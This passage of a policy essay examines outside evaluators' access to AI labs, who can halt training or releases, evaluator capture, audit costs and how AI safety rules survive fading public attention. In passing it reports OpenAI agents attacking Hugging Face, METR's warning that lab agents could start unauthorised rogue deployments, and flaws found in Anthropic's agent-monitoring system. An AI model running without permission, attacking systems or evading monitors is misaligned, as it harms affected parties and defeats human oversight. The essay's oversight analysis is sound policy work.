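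In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their companies. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. In October, six people from METR received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

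Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval before it publishes.

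OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. One of them, the research lab Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack.

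The other arrangements vary. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. METR's agreement is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The fourth organization, Goodfire, will help OpenAI debug its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles consulting more than inspection.

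*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports critics' objection that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But approved interviews are a poor way to learn about problems that managers don't know about or would prefer not to discuss, and structural secrecy at NASA worked in much the same way.

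Whether this program counts as progress depends on the baseline. The best technical access OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 in 2025 was to versions of the model without its usual safeguards (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Working inside the company and reading its training records is a large improvement on that, but the program falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the program but worries that OpenAI now cites only the looser commitment in the White House accord. An auditor should keep comparing access with the September promise, because otherwise slightly better access next year will look like success.

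### Who can order a stop

None of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they run without permission, but not ones that would be hard to stop. METR expected this danger to grow substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not quite the danger METR had described. Still, METR could warn the companies but could not make them strengthen their controls.

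Governments have more power, at least in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are too new to have a record of results. They are also best suited to models on sale, so it is less clear how quickly the Commission could stop a dangerous experiment inside an American laboratory.

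The UK's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff and public money, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its American counterpart began on the same basis. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors and a board committee at each company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work and has no legal force.

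| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can refuse access | Who can halt work | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's funders | Anthropic, in set categories | Anthropic | METR, with narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, except for computing and workspace | OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, but only on released models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer | The institute, within confidentiality agreements |
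| European Commission | Taxpayers | Nobody, without risking a fine | The Commission, for models on the EU market | The Commission, except for trade secrets |
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | The company | Left open |

American states are adding their own requirements. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so nobody can yet judge how they work. California plans a public registry of AI auditors to help distinguish qualified auditors from unqualified ones. A registry can also make conflicts of interest easier to spot, but being listed doesn't by itself give an auditor the right to enter a company.

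In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut them down. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that officials cited a risk that people would bypass the safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. The government could evidently act fast, but outsiders cannot tell whether a sudden order is justified without a published assessment.

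Anthropic has proposed a slower route, in which officials would ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that a similar plan in the Senate had stalled by October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's statement that an independent evaluator's assessment should support such a request. Requiring a court order would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also put the burden of proof on the government, so a model whose tests were inconclusive would go ahead. A company could also weaken the government's case by limiting the evaluator's access.

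A stronger design would separate a temporary stop from a permanent one. An inspector who found a serious, unexplained failure could halt the work for a few days, and the company would have to show that it was safe to resume. Anyone who wanted a longer ban would then have to persuade a court. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar inside companies, where safety staff could delay a release and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. If that is too much power to give safety staff, companies could at least be required to answer every safety objection in writing, as NASA's administrator in effect did in 2006.

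### How inspectors drift

Inspectors can come to accept a danger just as the people they inspect do, usually for understandable reasons, the most obvious of which is access. METR and Redwood told Reuters that OpenAI's feedback changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the July attack but removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents affected how they wrote and edited the report. They deserve credit for saying so, but an evaluator who has to be invited back has a reason to soften each report a little.

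Money can have the same effect. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Transluce's terms fit these conditions well. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, but Accenture also sells services based on Claude, so it would have trouble meeting the first condition. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. This makes it less dependent on any developer, although its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

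Shared expertise is harder to avoid, because people who understand the most advanced models mostly learned by building them or by working with those who did. It can lead evaluators to miss the same flaws as the company. Suppose the company's tests and the evaluator's tests each miss a certain kind of flaw 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it only 1 percent of the time, but if the evaluator uses the company's tests or designs new ones with the same blind spot, the figure stays close to 10 percent. Hiring some evaluators from fields such as aviation or computer security would help, as long as they also had colleagues who understood the models.

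Staff who hope to work for a company later may also hesitate to criticize it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to notice that one company had accepted a risk its rivals still refused.

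One remedy is for evaluators to record how each inspection went, as Transluce plans to do by publishing what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did this in the same form, outsiders could see whether access was shrinking from one review to the next. A deadline for publication would help too. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for a company to fix problems before the public hears of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a fixed limit a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

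### Do audits favor large companies?

An audit takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large company's. A $5 million audit would be 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. Large developers could therefore support strict audits partly because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. There are also few qualified evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already engaged several of the best known.

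Lawmakers can reduce the burden of audit costs on small companies by exempting them, as California does with its strictest rules, or by charging a levy in proportion to revenue. At 0.1 percent, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, enough for ten audits at $5 million each. A public body could then choose and pay the auditors, so companies couldn't pick inspectors they like. The US nuclear regulator already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. But an exemption based only on revenue would be a mistake, because a small company can release a dangerous model. The duty to be audited should depend on what the model can do, with public money for companies that can't pay.

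### Do audits miss the engineering causes?

Inspectors should test the equipment as well as the paperwork. This answers the objection that a shuttle seal, a single sensor and a leaking fuel pipe are engineering faults, which no audit of procedures will find. The Nimrod's safety case supports that objection. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, all of which a reviewer would have missed by checking only that the system existed.

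A small team can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners who rotate. Suppose evaluators can read a random 2 percent of a company's records of its agents' actions. If 100 records in the full set contain signs of a serious flaw, the evaluators have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only 10 do, the chance falls to 18 percent.

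AI tools can read far more than human evaluators can. The investigators of the July attack relied heavily on such tools but warned that they had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. The evaluators would do better to concentrate on the riskiest experiments and ask employees where to look. Employees must therefore be able to talk to the evaluators without first getting the company's permission.

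## How to keep rules in force when attention fades

Inspectors get their legal powers from politicians, who are most willing to grant them while voters are worried. The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 caused plenty of worry. But most AI safety laws are still proposals or have yet to take full effect, so their effect will depend largely on what happens after public attention fades.

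### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that Americans' interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in five stages.

1. The problem is already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
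4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject or grow bored, and a newer problem takes its place.
5. Interest revives only now and then, but the agencies and programs created in the second stage usually carry on.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting in themselves. AI fits this description only partly. The incidents of 2026 directly harmed few people, and half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But new models keep AI in the news, while poverty and bad public transport rarely stay there.

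### Whether a burst of attention leaves anything behind

Downs relied on his own observations. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, so attention seemed to leave government permanently busier.

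That figure may be too high, because the first "decade" in the data lasts less than seven years and the last one twelve and a half. If we divide the counts by the actual number of years, activity in defense, international affairs and welfare still rose after the peak, but it fell by about 20 percent in transportation and by more than a third in housing. As Peters and Hogwood acknowledge, a reorganization can also leave policy unchanged.

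Their evidence on timing is more useful to reformers. In 11 of 12 policy areas, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or the next. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* likewise describes American policy as mostly stable, with occasional dramatic changes. Reformers may therefore have to wait years for a good chance to pass a new law.

Public concern also depends on who reports the news. Nisbet (2006) applied a model of attention cycles to 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in two American newspapers. The model includes which journalists cover a subject and how much space opinion pages give it. Plant biotechnology stayed much less controversial in the United States than elsewhere, so a new technology doesn't automatically set off the cycle.

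### Bank rules after the 2008 crisis

The legal scholar John Coffee found a similar pattern in finance. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he observes that legislators seem to reform securities law only after a crash, as far back as the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Oversight tightens after the crash and loosens as markets recover, a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve". He attributes this only partly to fading memory. Banks also gain a lot from looser rules and can lobby for them every year, while the millions of people who would pay for the next crisis have little reason to organize until it comes.

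The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the 2008 crisis.

| Date | Change to bank rules | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Banks with at least $50 billion in assets come under stricter supervision | Tighter |
| May 2018 | Congress raises the main threshold to $250 billion | Looser |
| July 2023 | After three large bank failures, regulators propose higher capital requirements | Tighter, but never adopted in that form |
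| November 2025 | Regulators reduce a capital requirement for the largest banks | Looser |

Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that failed in 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, four times the original threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession, would not have covered it until 2024. An earlier test might not have saved the bank, because rising interest rates caused much of its trouble and the tests at the time focused on recessions. Coffee (2018) suggested that stress testing might be the most useful part of Dodd-Frank, and thought it predictable that politicians would cut it back.

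The dates fit his account, but they also match changes in the party holding the White House. A Democrat was president when the rules tightened in 2010 and when regulators proposed to tighten them in 2023, and President Trump was in office for both of the later loosenings. Party doesn't explain everything, because more than a dozen Democratic senators voted for the 2018 law, and President Obama signed a law relaxing securities rules in 2012, two years after Dodd-Frank.

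The rules also did not return to where they started. Large American banks still hold roughly twice as much capital, relative to their risks, as they did in early 2009. Some legal scholars worry about the opposite danger to the one Coffee describes. They argue that crisis laws are so hard to repeal in the American system that their mistakes accumulate. Both views are partly right, because Congress has left most of Dodd-Frank in place, but it and regulators have loosened thresholds and requirements within the law.

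### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits moved away from safety within about two years. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its declaration. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, put much more emphasis on economic development and access to AI.

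Supporters of the change see it as a correction, because the first summit paid little attention to what poorer countries wanted from AI, while critics think it diluted the focus on catastrophic risk. The new subjects deserved attention, but governments could have added them without giving less time to catastrophic risk.

Some of what the early summits started has lasted, as Downs would have expected. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, still appears, and companies have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. The British and American AI safety institutes also survive, although both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

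### Three laws that became weaker or later

| Law | Earlier version | Later version | How supporters describe the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) required a way to shut models down, outside audits, and no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 53 (2025) requires published frameworks and incident reports | Correction |
| New York | The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | The amended act drops the ban and cuts that fine to $1 million | Correction, to match California |
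| European Union | Duties for high-risk uses of AI begin in August 2026 and August 2027 | They begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Preparation time |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost even if people used them for harmless purposes. He then asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on their report for SB 53 and presented it as a way to put their recommendations into law. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 would have been, but it is stricter than the rules California had in 2024. It also passed in a fairly quiet year for AI accidents, so legislators don't always need a disaster to act, at least when the law is modest.

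Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Her office presented the result as a common standard with California, which helps companies that would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules. But the amendments removed the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which New York could have kept while matching California's reporting requirements. They did add a permanent office to oversee developers.

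The European case is the only one of the three in which lawmakers postponed duties that were already law with fixed starting dates. The duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into products such as toys. The separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models kept their original dates. The European Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards explaining how to comply with the postponed duties were late. More than a hundred civil society groups nevertheless called its wider package of changes a rollback. Late standards make compliance harder but don't make the systems safer. Whether the delay serves as preparation depends on whether companies and standards bodies use the extra time, and whether lawmakers ask for more in 2027.

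### What the alarm of 2026 produced

Congress gained and lost its chance to pass an AI safety law before the election within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

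By September 16, Congress's window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, the two lead negotiators said their talks had reached a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed their voluntary accord the same day. The United States and China had also agreed that month to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, but their agreement doesn't limit either country's companies.

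| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | No agreed text |
| FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model | Sponsor rewriting it in the House |
| Ban on superintelligence | Introduced in both houses |
| Bill to make data centers pay more for the power grid | Passed the Senate 62–33, awaiting the House |
| State and local ballot measures against data centers | Voters passed more than 40 |
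| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

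The polls don't yet show whether concern has fallen. In September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and AP was still using that figure in December. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Soon afterwards, the poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. These two results can't be compared directly, because people can be concerned about a risk without considering it high. To detect a decline, a pollster would have to repeat one question in the same words, but November's exit poll asked yet another question.

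Attention may shift from safety to other AI issues before it leaves AI altogether. In November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive put chip exports to China at the center of the debate in Congress, and lawmakers tried to add export limits to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues list both the scandal and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want Congress to investigate. The scandal could take time away from safety, although Congress can look into both.

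The data center bill is also only loosely related to what alarmed people in the summer. It would make facilities that use more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of connecting them to the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. That may be fair to other customers, but it wouldn't make any model safer. Voters can see higher electricity bills more easily than a weakness in a sandbox, so politicians may find the bills easier to act on.

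### Duties that start without another vote

A rule is easier to keep if it stays in force when legislators do nothing. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 60 percent chance of supporting an AI rule in a quiet year, independently of one another. If the rule expires unless all three renew it, its chance of surviving is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If it continues unless all three repeal it, its chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Real politicians influence one another, and Congress can override a president's veto, but a rule that stays in force by default would still have a large advantage.

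New York's RAISE Act has this advantage, since its duties begin in January even if nobody in the legislature is thinking about AI. The Montreal Protocol is stronger evidence, because countries had to keep to its schedule of cuts unless they agreed to change it. Lawmakers can still move a date, as they did in Europe, but they have to do it publicly and by passing another law.

A law should also state its most important requirements in its own text, because leaving them for regulators to write later gives companies another chance to weaken them after most voters have lost interest. Dodd-Frank left regulators to write nearly 400 rules, and five years later they had finished fewer than two-thirds. A rule on bankers' bonuses was due in 2011, and in 2024 regulators were proposing it for the third time.

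### Bodies with their own budgets

Downs pointed out that the Office of Economic Opportunity, created in the 1960s to fight poverty, still existed after public interest had faded, though it was underfunded. Congress replaced it soon afterward, in 1975, and abolished its successor in 1981, but some of its programs, such as Head Start for young children, continued in other departments.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created by Dodd-Frank, is a better test of financial independence because its money comes from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half, and its new leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff. A separate budget protects an agency from gradual neglect, but gives it much less protection against a government that wants to stop its work.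 An AI regulator would need both a reliable income and legal duties that outsiders can enforce in court.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has neither. Lau and colleagues describe it as a rapid-response body that will use members' contacts to assess incidents and advise Congress. That could speed up the response to the next incident, but a caucus depends on its members' interest, which tends to fade.

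### Reports on fixed dates

An agency's mandatory annual report gives journalists and legislators a reason to return to a subject when nothing dramatic has happened. UNEP's annual reports have done this for climate policy, but emissions haven't fallen. The UK's Climate Change Committee has had more influence, partly because the law requires the government to respond to its reports. AI legislation could likewise require officials to accept or reject each recommendation publicly by a deadline.

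The date also needs to suit how fast the risk changes. After 2018, the Federal Reserve tested banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size only every other year, and the bank failed before its first test. AI changes faster than banking, so a two-year cycle would suit it even less.

### Laws drafted before the next incident

It helps to have a bill ready before an opportunity comes. In the Senate talks of September 2026, negotiators were still disagreeing about basic terms when the opportunity passed. By contrast, when the California train crash of 2008 made Congress willing to act, accident investigators had long been asking for automatic controls, so legislators had a proposal to start from.

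The FRONTIER Act could serve the same purpose. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the rewritten bill would override state AI laws only when they are less strict than the federal rules. The September draft would have overridden them more broadly. Settling this in advance matters because a hurried federal law could replace stronger state rules with weaker ones, and people might still welcome it as progress.

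Ready-made bills also carry a risk, because officials and lobbyists can use an emergency to pass something they already wanted. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had already been seeking. Committees should therefore hold hearings on emergency AI bills in quiet periods, when opponents have time to find the flaws. After an incident, legislators should have to explain which parts of the bill would have prevented it.

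Laws passed in alarm are often badly aimed, even when nobody exploits the alarm. Some critics of financial reform think legislation after a crash is so likely to be flawed that lawmakers should avoid it. Coffee's account suggests that avoiding it would often mean no reform at all, since the industry has most of the influence in calm periods. It is more practical to pass the law and schedule a review.

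An AI law could require an independent review after two years and a vote on any changes the reviewers recommend, with the existing rules staying in force until legislators agree on better ones. The review should not take the form of an expiry date, which can end rules that legislators still support. A US law protecting companies that shared information about cyber threats lapsed during a government shutdown in October 2025, although some members of both parties wanted to renew it. Congress soon revived it, but only temporarily.
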